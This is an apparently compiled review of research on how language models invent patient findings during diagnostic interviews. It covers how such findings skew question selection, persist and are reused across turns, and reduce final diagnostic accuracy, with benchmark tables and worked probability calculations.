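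Choosing the question that reduces entropy more can also lead away from the correct diagnosis, even when every recorded finding is true. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) shows this in a single case, a simulated patient with viral pharyngitis (a sore throat caused by a virus) who has reported a cough. A system that chose questions by entropy asked about pain. The "yes" lowered the normalised entropy from 0.718 to 0.624 but put a general upper respiratory infection in first place. A system that also weighed the risk of a wrong diagnosis asked about sweating. The "no" raised the entropy slightly, to 0.723, but left the correct diagnosis in first place.

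### The question that nobody asks

The zero in the last row of the table may do more harm than the change from fever to immobility. Before the fabrication, asking about the calf had an expected gain of 0.11 bits. Once the system has recorded the swelling as certain, it assigns a probability of 1 to the answer "yes", and a "yes" would leave its beliefs where they are. The expected gain is

$$H(P) - 1 \cdot H(P) = 0 .$$

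The question that would most directly expose the error scores lower than any other question with some chance of changing the differential. A system that always picks the highest-scoring question will therefore never ask it.

An invented negative finding can remove the best question. Suppose the system in the example fills in a normal temperature, as the nursing software in Taiwan did during testing. "No fever" lowers the probability of pneumonia from 40% to 13% and raises that of chest-wall pain to 60%. It also reduces the expected information gain of the fever question from 0.43 bits to zero, so the system has no reason to ask it, even though the patient has a fever and would have said so.

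A system can behave the same way without calculating a gain. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a consultation system in which one prompt instructs the model to ask about the most important missing information listed in an "evidence-gap report". If the case summary already contains calf swelling, there is no reason for the report to list it as a gap. The later version of AMIE, which asks questions to fill gaps in a patient profile, would be vulnerable to the same problem. MeDxAgent's prompt also forbids repeating or rephrasing earlier questions. This saves turns when the earlier answer was recorded correctly, but it stops the system from asking again if it misrecorded what the patient said.

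One alternative is to store each finding with a degree of confidence. *MoBayes* replaces the likelihood with

$$L_{\text{eff}}(d) = c \cdot P(e \mid d) + (1 - c),$$

where $c$ runs from 0 to 1. At $c = 1$ the system treats the finding as certain. At $c = 0$ the likelihood is the same for every disease, so the finding has no effect.

In the chest-pain example, recording the swelling with a confidence of 0.9 would put embolism at 44% instead of 67%. Fever would again be the best question, with a gain of 0.33 bits against 0.30 for immobility. Asking about the calf could also have some value, since the system would no longer be sure about it. The average confidence in the *MoBayes* benchmarks was about 0.9, so this value isn't extreme. But the formula helps only if the invented finding receives a confidence below 1, and a language model that has just written "calf swelling" may give it as much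 confidence as anything the patient said.

### How MedClarify chooses a question

The example used known probabilities for three diseases, but in many recent systems a language model supplies the diseases, questions and probabilities. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) built such a system, which chooses questions using a version of expected information gain.

At each turn, MedClarify prompts the model for five candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence score between 0.1 and 1. It then pairs the leading diagnosis with each of the others and generates questions meant to refute the leading one and support the alternative. It also generates one more question to identify diseases that aren't on the list. For every candidate question, the system prompts the model twice, once assuming the patient says "yes" and once assuming "no", and each prompt produces a new hypothetical differential.

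The system scores the question by what Wong and colleagues call diagnostic expected information gain,

$$0.5 \cdot \mathrm{IG} + 0.35 \cdot \mathrm{Div} + 0.15 \cdot \mathrm{Con}.$$

IG is the fall in entropy. Div is larger when the two hypothetical answers lead to diagnoses from unrelated parts of medicine, as measured by the chapters of the International Classification of Diseases. Con is larger for questions that keep a broad range of diagnoses open. MedClarify asks the highest-scoring question, adds the answer to the case description and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It stops when one diagnosis is far enough ahead or after ten questions.

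IG differs from the standard formula only in giving "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are. The earlier medical dialogue system in *Ask Patients with Patience* (2025) instead calculates the probability of each response from the candidate diseases. Even with MedClarify's equal weights, the invented swelling in the chest-pain example would change the preferred question from fever (0.51 against 0.21 for immobility) to immobility (0.26 against 0.18 for fever), if IG alone determined the choice.

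With equal weights, the system would also count a "no" as heavily as a "yes" when scoring a question about the calf itself, even though the record lists swelling. If the "no" led the model to discard that entry, embolism would drop to 14% and the entropy would rise from 1.25 to 1.44 bits, while a "yes" would change nothing. IG for the question would be about −0.09 because correcting the error would make the system less certain. The Div term might raise the total, but only if the two answers produced different lists of diseases.

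Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases from a medical journal's picture quizzes, MEDIQ and a set of medical exam questions. The system started with only the patient's age, sex and main symptom, then interviewed a simulated patient that had the full case. The main experiments used Llama 3.3-70B, an open-weight model.

| Correct first diagnosis (%) | Journal quizzes | MEDIQ | Exam questions |
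|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden details, no questions | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| Hidden details, ordinary questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
| Hidden details, MedClarify | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| Full case, no questions | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |

Wong and colleagues lead with MedClarify's average improvement of 26.9 percentage points over immediate diagnosis. A comparison system that simply asked the model for a question to narrow the differential achieved 21.2 of those points. MedClarify's method added the other 5.7 and needed slightly fewer questions per case (8.96 against 9.81). With the stronger GPT-5.1, the gain on the MEDIQ cases shrank to 2.3 points (from 48.1% to 50.4%).

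It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing better questions, because MedClarify also revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Wong and colleagues attribute the faster fall in its entropy to both features. MedClarify's stated confidence also matched its actual accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the comparison system.

One MedClarify example suggests how questions can affect the diagnosis. A 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest caused by acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The comparison system asked mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, including questions about immobility and leg swelling, and diagnosed a heart condition. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or drunk alcohol, and reached the right diagnosis. The example involved no fabricated finding,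 so a system can ask too narrow a set of questions even without one.

### Where invented probabilities come in

In MedClarify's calculation, the language model supplies the confidence scores and predicts how the differential would look after each answer. It also produced the table of similarities between chapters of the disease classification, where chapters 1 and 4, for example, have a similarity of 0.65. Wong and colleagues argue that the confidence scores need only rank the diagnoses sensibly. A sensible ranking is enough to pick a leading disease, but entropy also depends on the distances between scores, so two models with the same ranking could choose different questions.

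These are errors of medical knowledge or judgement, and they can occur even when every fact about the patient is right. A model that overestimates how often embolism causes a swollen calf will misinterpret a real swelling. Better medical statistics would correct the overestimate, but they would not stop a model from inventing a swelling.

A fabricated finding could enter MedClarify's case description when the system updates it. A language model condenses each question and answer into a sentence and adds it to the description, which the system uses to generate the next differential. If that sentence contains a detail the patient didn't give, all later questions depend on it. The hypothetical "yes" answers are another possible source. If a simulated "yes" to leg swelling were added to the case, it would become a fabricated finding. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened. Wong and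 colleagues warn that fabricated content can influence the differential, the questions and the final diagnosis, but they didn't measure any of these effects.

In the MedClarify experiments, hiding the laboratory results from otherwise complete cases lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and hiding the imaging results lowered it by 16.6. MedClarify could recover some of the loss by asking about the missing results. If the record had contained fabricated normal results instead, there would have been less reason to ask.

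### Whether ordinary models choose questions this way

Most language models that interview patients generate the next question from the conversation, and perhaps their own notes, without calculating the gain from asking it. The worked example applies to them only to the extent that their questions resemble those the calculation would select.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) scored various models' questions using a normalised version of expected information gain. In a blind test with 200 pairs of questions, the score agreed with people's preferences 76.5% of the time. Models whose questions scored higher generally identified the right answer more often, and for nearly all models the remaining uncertainty fell from turn to turn. Some of these tests used the guessing game Twenty Questions, where the answers are simpler than a patient's.

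In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, between GPT-5.6 and a decision tree. They built simulated patients with up to four conditions at once and let GPT-5.6 interview some with respiratory illnesses. The tree chose from the same list of questions and always picked the one that most reduced uncertainty about the set of diagnoses. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree and gained less information.

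The models in *CLIMB* kept asking about the diagnosis suggested by the opening findings, and found a second condition mainly when a finding they already had pointed to it. None of the six models identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. Further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses.

Such behaviour could make a fabricated finding more harmful than the calculation implies. In the example, the system asked about immobility because the answer would have been informative given its false beliefs. If the answer was "no", a system that calculates the gain would reconsider the alternatives, but a model that only pursues the diagnosis it ranks highest might go on to ask about recent surgery or earlier clots.

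Ordinary models may also update poorly on new information. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often proposed answers that earlier replies had ruled out, and became confident too soon. Both problems grew as the conversation got longer. Losing earlier information could occasionally help, if the model dropped an invented finding, but it is just as likely to drop a true one. *BED-LLM* also warns about judging questions by how unpredictable their answers are, because a question is useless if its answer would be equally uncertain whichever candidate were correct.

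### Measuring the quality of questions

Two medical benchmarks evaluate how models question patients. *A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) presents Q4Dx, a collection of synthetic cases built from lists of symptoms and diseases. Each case has three versions, which reveal 100%, 80% or 50% of the relevant symptoms at the start. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini generated the questions, the patients' replies and the intermediate diagnoses.

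Q4Dx measures the accuracy of the first guess, the average number of questions before the correct diagnosis, and how efficiently the questions approach that diagnosis. In an earlier version, *Asking the Right Questions*, the stated aim is to reach an accurate diagnosis with the fewest and shortest questions possible.

Q4Dx is well suited to studying missing information because it has three versions of each case, which disclose different amounts about the same patient. The versions don't show what happens when a listed symptom is false. A fabricated finding would probably increase the number of questions needed, but so would poor medical knowledge. A fabrication that happens to support the correct disease could even improve the score by moving that disease to the top of the differential early.

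EviMed, which Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, introduced, measures how much of the relevant evidence a model collects. It contains 1,000 cases from five sources, ranging from common complaints to rare diseases. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to break each case into small separate facts. A simulated patient holds the symptoms and history, and a simulated reporter holds the test results. If $E$ is the set of relevant facts and $\hat{E}$ the set that the model obtained, the information coverage rate is

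$$\mathrm{ICR} = \frac{|\hat{E} \cap E|}{|E|}.$$

When ten models had up to 16 turns per case, their diagnostic success was on average about 20 percentage points lower than when they received the full case at once. GPT-5's success rate fell from 75% to 37% on rare diseases and from 97.5% to 78% on cases adapted from medical exams.

Questioning and diagnosing were partly separate skills, so a model that reasons well may still choose its questions badly. Averaged over the five sources, GPT-5 collected 43.9% of the relevant facts and diagnosed 56.8% of the cases correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, collected 50.1% of the facts but diagnosed only 22.3% of the cases correctly. Long and colleagues then combined models in a system that checks whether the evidence supports a proposed diagnosis and asks for more if it doesn't. The success rate was 58.2% when Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions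 and GPT-5-mini did the reasoning, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both.

When the researchers varied the turn limit for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of difficult cases, coverage and success rose sharply over the first few turns and then levelled off. A false finding that diverts the opening questions could therefore do more harm than one that appears late, although the experiment didn't test this.

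Coverage is useful for studying fabrication because a model gets credit only for facts that the simulated patient or reporter released. An invented swelling doesn't raise the score, but it doesn't directly lower it either, so a model could collect half of the evidence and fabricate the other half without any sign of the fabrication in its coverage. GPT-5's low coverage and high success are compatible with good reasoning from few facts, but someone would have to read its reasoning to find out whether it also filled gaps with invented facts. Long and colleagues add that more than one set of facts may justify the same diagnosis, which makes any single list of relevant evidence debatable.

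Zhan (2026) reports a similar pattern across 468 cases and 15 models. Having to gather evidence over several turns reduced diagnostic accuracy by 12.75% and the quality of the supporting evidence by 24.36%. The error analysis linked these losses to inefficient questions and premature closure, but did not estimate how often a false finding caused either.

### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to isolate how a fabricated finding affects the next question, but several change the findings a model sees and support parts of the argument.

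*CLIMB* comes closest to testing how a false finding affects the next question. Kesmen and colleagues interviewed each patient in one group twice, opening with a complaint from one of the patient's two conditions and then with a complaint from the other. In another group, they kept the patient's record fixed and varied only the two symptoms after the first complaint. Because the patient stayed the same, differences between interviews can show the influence of the opening. However, all the symptoms were real, so following them up was reasonable, and the main outcome was which conditions the model found.

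*MedEinst* (2026) tests whether models change their diagnosis when one decisive detail of the patient's history changes. In one pair of cases, the symptoms and family history are identical, but one patient has previously had a collapsed lung and the other a clot in a deep vein. This is close to the comparison needed for the calf swelling example, but each history is true for its patient, and the model receives all the information at once, so it doesn't choose a follow-up question.

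False input can change a diagnosis. In a case from Luo and colleagues, the patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain psychiatric drugs, with fever, rigid muscles and confusion. The simulated patient also reported a pounding headache and neck pain that were not in the case file. Together with the fever, these suggested meningitis, and four of the five models diagnosed it. But the patient was also instructed to deny things, so the false symptoms may not have been the only cause. The case also differs from one in which a model invents a finding, which would never appear in the patient's words. Here, the models heard the symptoms from the patient and had good reason to ask about them.

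Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by stopping an interview after the opening message and giving the same model two versions of its own notes, one accurate and one with calf swelling added. They would leave the conversation unchanged and generate the next question many times from each version. A third version with an irrelevant false finding, such as a mild rash on the hand, would show whether any extra entry has an effect. If the researchers scored all the questions using the probabilities from the accurate notes, the difference between versions would be the information lost in that turn. Counting how often the model asked about the calf would show whether it ever checks a finding already in its notes.

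## How fabricated claims persist and are reused across turns

The invented calf swelling in the chest-pain case has so far distorted one differential and one question, and any further damage depends on how the model uses it in later turns. The claim first appears in the summary the model writes after the patient's opening message. If the model lists the swelling again at turn three, the claim has persisted. If the model then asks about earlier clots because it reasons that a swollen calf makes a clot likely, it has reused the claim as a premise. If the model cites the swelling in its closing assessment as grounds for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, the claim has become part of the final evidence.

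A fabricated claim does not have to pass through every stage. One model may copy "calf swelling" from summary to summary without using it, while another may stop mentioning the calf but keep embolism at the top of its list. Counting repetitions would flag only the first model, although the second may do more harm.

### How MedBench v5 follows a claim

The most detailed measurements come from MedBench v5, the June 2026 benchmark that supplied the definition of an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues took 90 cases, five from each of 18 datasets, and made eight versions of each, for a total of 720 scenarios. The baseline version presents the information in its original order. The other seven use three changes, alone and in every combination: withholding objective evidence such as laboratory results or scans, inserting a statement that contradicts the rest of the case, and delaying test results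 until a later turn. In one contradiction, a patient's hepatitis tests are negative, but another line reports a positive result for hepatitis B.

Fifty of the cases use text only, 15 include images, and 25 come from tasks for agent systems. The researchers ran three leading models on each group. A model judge read every conversation alongside a log of what the researchers had withheld, inserted or delayed, and marked the unsupported claims in each turn. All the figures below depend on that judge, and some are based on few events. They also use Ding and colleagues' broad definition, which covers more than fabricated findings.

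From these marks, Ding and colleagues calculate eight ratios. Two describe the first appearance of a claim:

$$
\text{numerical fabrication} = \frac{\text{fabricated numbers}}{\text{all numbers stated}}, \qquad
\text{unsupported share} = \frac{\text{unsupported factual claims}}{\text{all factual claims}} .
$$

An invented temperature counts towards numerical fabrication, and an invented operation or allergy counts towards the unsupported share. Another pair covers the later turns:

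$$
\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims that reappear}}{\text{unsupported claims introduced}}, \qquad
\text{reuse} = \frac{\text{times later reasoning builds on one}}{\text{opportunities to do so}} .
$$

At the end of the conversation, the judge examines the evidence that the model gives for its conclusion:

$$
\text{dependency} = \frac{\text{unsupported items of final evidence}}{\text{all items of final evidence}}, \qquad
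\text{critical omission} = \frac{\text{critical evidence left out}}{\text{opportunities to use such evidence}} .
$$

Critical omission mainly concerns genuine evidence that would weaken a line of reasoning built on an unsupported claim. Ignoring a reported fever while arguing for embolism would be an example. The remaining ratios describe how a model reacts to contradictions in the case:

$$
\text{suppression} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims withdrawn or revised}}{\text{unsupported claims that contradictions expose}}, \qquad
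\text{generation} = \frac{\text{new unsupported claims that contradictions trigger}}{\text{contradictions}} .
$$

A model can suppress a fabricated claim by withdrawing it, admitting the inconsistency or asking for clarification. It generates a new one if, for example, it makes up an explanation to reconcile two conflicting statements. The suppression ratio should be high and the other seven low.

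Ding and colleagues exclude a conversation from a ratio's average, rather than counting it as zero, if it offers no opportunity for the behavior that ratio measures. They therefore average persistence only over conversations in which the model has already made an unsupported claim, so persistence can double even if the model makes no more unsupported claims than before.

### What changes when evidence is missing and late

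In the text cases, persistence was highest when the researchers both withheld and delayed evidence. The table compares that condition with the baseline.

| Baseline → evidence withheld and delayed | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.7-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical fabrication | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.10 |
| Unsupported share of claims | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
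| Persistence | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.23 |
| Reuse as a premise | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
| Unsupported share of final evidence | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.08 |
| Critical omission | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Relevant share of questions | 0.90 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.80 | 0.94 → 0.81 |
| Redundant share of questions | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.06 → 0.20 | 0.06 → 0.19 |

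Persistence rose by 0.10 or 0.11 for every model, while the unsupported share of claims rose by at most 0.02. If Claude Opus 4.7 made 1,000 factual claims, about 90 would be unsupported at baseline, and 9 of those would reappear. With evidence withheld and delayed, about 110 would be unsupported, and 22 of those would reappear. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages, but it shows how a benchmark that counted only new fabrications could miss most of the change.

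How often a model repeated its unsupported claims did not closely track how often it built on them. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated twice as large a share of its unsupported claims but built on them hardly more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates of repetition and reuse both roughly doubled.

The unsupported share of the final evidence never exceeded 0.08 in this condition, but a larger share of diagnoses may have been affected. If each answer cites ten items of evidence, and each item has an independent 6% chance of being unsupported, then $1 - 0.94^{10}$, or 46%, of answers would contain at least one unsupported item. Unsupported items probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower this figure. The share also excludes any claim that shaped the differential early and then dropped out of the text.

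The judge also classified the models' questions. A question counts as relevant if its answer would be clinically useful, and as redundant if it is irrelevant, repeats an earlier question or asks for something the conversation has already supplied. Both measures are shares of all the questions a model asked. Qwen3.7-Max's share of redundant questions rose from about one in 17 to one in five.

Ding and colleagues changed the available evidence, which could affect both the persistence of claims and the quality of questions. The persistent claims may therefore not have caused the worse questions the way they do in the worked example of the calf swelling. The user's messages also follow a script, so the model's questions don't change the replies, and the delayed test result arrives in its scheduled turn even after a poor question. In a real interview, a poor question can cause the model to miss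 a finding, so the benchmark probably understates the effect persistent claims can have.

### Whether missed contradictions explain persistence

Ding and colleagues attribute persistence mainly to models overlooking contradictions and failing to revise their diagnosis when new evidence arrives. The image cases fit this account fairly well. When evidence was withheld and delayed, the share of contradictions that the models detected fell from 1.00 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.39 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.29 for GPT-5.5. Their persistence ratios rose from 0.05–0.11 to 0.33–0.39.

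In the text cases, however, persistence rose even though contradiction detection was 1.00 for all three models. The models also didn't become much worse at revising their diagnoses. The share of justified revisions fell from 0.97 to 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 0.99 to 0.94 for Qwen3.7-Max, and rose from 0.94 to 0.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cases in which a model kept an outdated diagnosis stayed at zero for Claude and became rarer for the other two.

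A score of 1.00 is weak evidence on its own because the researchers inserted no contradictions in this condition. The score can reflect only conflicts already in the cases, and there may have been very few, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.00 at baseline.

In the cases where Ding and colleagues also inserted a contradiction, detection was slightly lower, at 0.97 for Claude and 0.90 for the other two models. If missed contradictions were the main cause of persistence, it should have been at least as high as before, but it fell to 0.13, 0.12 and 0.08. They suggest that an open conflict can make a model more sensitive to uncertainty in a case, which would explain the fall.

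A simpler explanation for the rise is that an invented claim tends to last until some evidence conflicts with it, and withholding evidence removes potential conflicts. In the chest-pain conversation, nothing contradicts the calf swelling until somebody asks about the leg. A model could detect every contradiction in the case and still keep the invented swelling until the end.

When evidence arrives late, the extra turns may add to the effect. A claim with a 10% chance of reappearing in any one later turn has a 19% chance of reappearing at least once in two turns. But persistence stayed near or below its baseline when Ding and colleagues delayed evidence and inserted a contradiction without withholding anything (0.11, 0.14 and 0.09), so the number of turns can't fully explain the effect.

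The researchers' account could still hold in a narrower form. Contradiction detection concerns statements in the case that disagree with each other, and a model could be good at that without ever comparing new evidence with its own earlier claims. The suppression ratio comes closer to measuring that comparison. When evidence was withheld and delayed, the ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 0.78 for Qwen3.7-Max. It stayed at 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.7, but that model's persistence still doubled.

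### Noticing an error without dropping it

A model can also keep building on an error that it is able to recognise. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model over-commits to its early answer and, in defending it, makes errors it would otherwise avoid. In the same way, a model that has written down the calf swelling may explain it as a sign of a clot, even though it would reject the entry if asked whether the patient had mentioned her calf.

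*PHRBench* (2026) classifies a model's response to a false statement in the context as accepting it, working around it or correcting it. The researchers added false statements to 460 questions from biomedicine, chemistry, physics and programming, and tested 18 models. GPT-5.2 accepted the statement in 41.1% of its responses, worked around it in 55.2% and corrected it in 3.7%. The largest Qwen3 model had the highest correction rate, 39.1%, but only 24.9% of its responses both corrected the statement and reached the right answer. In some failures, the model recalled the relevant fact correctly but then followed the false statement instead.

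The researchers, not the models, supplied these false statements. Still, the results suggest how a claim like this can persist even when a model detects conflicts well. A model that works around the claim without correcting it may answer well in the current turn, but the claim stays in the conversation and the model can reuse it later. Correcting the claim helps only if the model keeps to the correction in later turns.

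### Telling reuse from repetition

*PHRBench* compares answers given with true and false context to test whether a statement affects the answer. The reuse ratio in MedBench v5 involves no such comparison. The judge reads the conversation and decides whether later reasoning builds on an unsupported claim, without knowing what the model would have concluded without that claim. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of errors in models that reason step by step, counts an error as propagated only if later reasoning depends on it, which repetition alone cannot establish.

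Researchers can test whether a model relies on an earlier claim by changing the claim and letting the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this outside medicine, using questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps. The researchers altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model finish. The model silently bypassed the error and reached the right answer in 45.3% of cases, corrected the error in 26.9%, and followed it to a wrong answer in 27.8%.

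Those figures use labels that a model judge had corrected. Labelling with simple rules had given a 43.0% share of wrong answers, so the labelling method makes a large difference. Since the models had already answered every question correctly, they may also have recovered more easily than they would on a difficult case.

The closest medical experiment takes the opposite approach and replaces a model's statements with better ones. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 7,031 questions about medical images. Each model described the image, recalled the relevant medical knowledge, and then combined the two into an answer. The researchers replaced the description, the knowledge or both with reference versions and asked the model to complete the rest.

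| Average gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Corrected description | Corrected knowledge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 12.7 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| MedFrameQA (several images) | 13.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

The models evidently relied on their own descriptions when answering, because correcting the descriptions improved the answers. On VQA-RAD, the radiology set, a corrected description fixed 73% of the wrong answers. The table also separates false findings from false medical knowledge. False findings were the larger problem on VQA-RAD, while false knowledge was the larger problem on the expert-level MedXpertQA, so better medical knowledge would help much more on MedXpertQA.

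The gains probably overstate the damage from invented findings. A corrected description removes false findings but also adds true ones that the model had overlooked, so part of the improvement comes from repairing omissions. The reference descriptions may also emphasise the details that point to the correct answer, because another model wrote them and Yang and colleagues kept only those that supported that answer. On the expert-level questions, a new description also turned 22% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones.

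All of this happened within a single answer. An equivalent experiment across turns would delete the calf swelling from the model's notes at turn three, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the final diagnoses.

### When one wrong answer follows another

Studies of longer conversations mostly record whether each answer is right, without tracking individual claims. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, March 2026) used conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer questions from the public. Five models answered 948 questions from 238 conversations in the original order, and each model could see its own earlier answers. GPT-4o compared every answer with the physician's and scored it as correct, partly correct or wrong.

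The models gave a wrong answer 35% to 44% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 6% to 22% of the time after a correct one. GPT-5 showed the greatest contrast, with 38.6% after a wrong answer and 6.3% after a correct one, although the 95% confidence interval for the 38.6% figure runs from 27.1% to 50.0%.

A simple calculation shows what these rates imply for a long conversation. Treat every answer as either correct or wrong, and assume that only the latest answer affects the next one. Let $a$ be the chance of a wrong answer after a correct one, $b$ the chance after a wrong one, and $w$ the long-run share of wrong answers. Once that share has settled, it is the same from one turn to the next, so

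$$
w = (1-w)\,a + w\,b, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{a}{1-b+a} .
$$

For GPT-5, this is 0.063 / (1 − 0.386 + 0.063), or about 9.3%. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, next to the share of answers that were actually wrong.

| | Wrong after correct (%) | Wrong after wrong (%) | Long-run share wrong, calculated (%) | Share wrong, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
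| GPT-5 | 6.3 | 38.6 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 35.1 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.3 | 44.1 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 40.9 | 27.1 | 21.7 |

The calculation is reasonably close for four of the models, even though it ignores partly correct answers, which made up 47.5% of GPT-5's total. It is furthest off for Llama. Only 6.2% of Llama's answers were fully correct, so its rate after a correct answer is based on a small and perhaps unusual set.

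Under these simplified assumptions, new errors affect GPT-5's long-run error rate more than errors that carry over from earlier turns. If a wrong answer had no effect on the next, the rate would fall from 9.3% to 6.3%. Halving the rate of new errors instead would lower it from 9.3% to 4.9%. The effect of a wrong answer also fades quickly. The chance of another error is 38.6% in the next turn, 18.8% in the second and 12.4% in the third. A false finding in a stored record might have a longer effect, because it stays there after the model gives a correct answer.

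These wrong answers are not all fabrications, because an answer also scored zero if it addressed the wrong problem, contained a harmful medical error, or was dangerously more or less urgent than the physician's.

Hard cases may explain part of the link between consecutive errors, and could in principle explain all of it. Suppose one conversation in ten is difficult, with a 65% chance of error at each turn, while the other nine have a 5% chance, and no answer affects the next. Overall, 11% of answers would be wrong. An answer would be wrong 40% of the time after a wrong answer and 7% of the time after a correct one, because a conversation with an error is more likely to be a difficult one. These figures are very close to GPT-5's.

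Munnangi and Savage tried to separate the two explanations by replacing the models' earlier answers with the physicians' and asking the later questions again. If earlier errors were the main problem, the scores should have improved. On the third question of each conversation, GPT-5's average score fell from 59.0 to 50.0 out of 100, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. Claude Haiku improved from 47.3 to 50.8, and Gemini's small gain wasn't statistically significant. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the later questions are inherently harder.

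That is good evidence that carried-over errors aren't the main reason average scores declined, but weaker evidence about what happens after a particular error. The researchers replaced all the earlier answers, most of which weren't wrong, with physicians' replies that averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's. Losing so much useful context could hide any benefit from removing a few false statements. A fairer test would repeat the comparison only for conversations in which the model had just made a mistake.

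Earlier errors can reduce later accuracy in tasks outside medicine. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into a model's history during long tasks and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as more errors were inserted, even in larger models. Because the researchers controlled the errors, harder questions can't explain the drop.

### Passing claims from one model to another

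Some systems hand the conversation to another model, which may keep a false claim or remove it. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hallucination Cascade*, using general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In chains of three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Only 7.3% of claims got worse when passed to the next model. The share of false claims that passed through unchanged fell from 24.7% at the first handover to 17.9% at the second.

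Some of the improvement came from deleting statements, and the models also deleted or distorted true ones. In a consultation, that would replace a fabricated finding with an omission. Llama evidently always came last, because its overall hallucination score matches the score for the third position to six decimal places. The drop may therefore reflect how Llama writes, and Jamshidi and colleagues would have to vary the order of the models to show that the handovers removed false claims.

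## What false findings cost in final accuracy

An interview can go wrong without any false finding, so the total accuracy that models lose by interviewing patients is only an upper limit on the loss caused by fabrication in those interviews.

### The total loss from interviewing the patient

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, made an early measurement of how much accuracy falls when a model has to interview a patient instead of reading the full case. Their test, CRAFT-MD, turns written cases into conversations with a simulated patient. Most of the 2,000 cases came from US medical licensing questions. With four answer options, GPT-4 diagnosed 82.0% of cases correctly from the full text and 62.7% after an interview. Without options, the figures were 48.6% and 26.4%.

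The researchers also rewrote each finished conversation as one paragraph that contained only what the simulated patient had revealed. When GPT-4 had answer options, this raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 66.9%, so having the information scattered across a conversation accounted for about four of the 19 points. Without options, the rewriting made no significant difference.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but current models still lose a lot of accuracy. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient or request examinations and tests. A separate program looks up each result in the published report and never makes one up. For comparison, the models also diagnosed every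 case when given the patient's full script and all the results.

| Correct or partly correct (%) | Full case | Own interview | GLM 5.3 Flash's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
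| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

The last column comes from a test of whether the models had failed to obtain the decisive findings or had misinterpreted them. Ravenda and colleagues removed the diagnoses from the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, and had the other models diagnose from them. All six improved, and Llama 4 Scout regained 24.4 of the 34.3 points it had lost. They conclude that most of the loss comes from findings the models never elicited.

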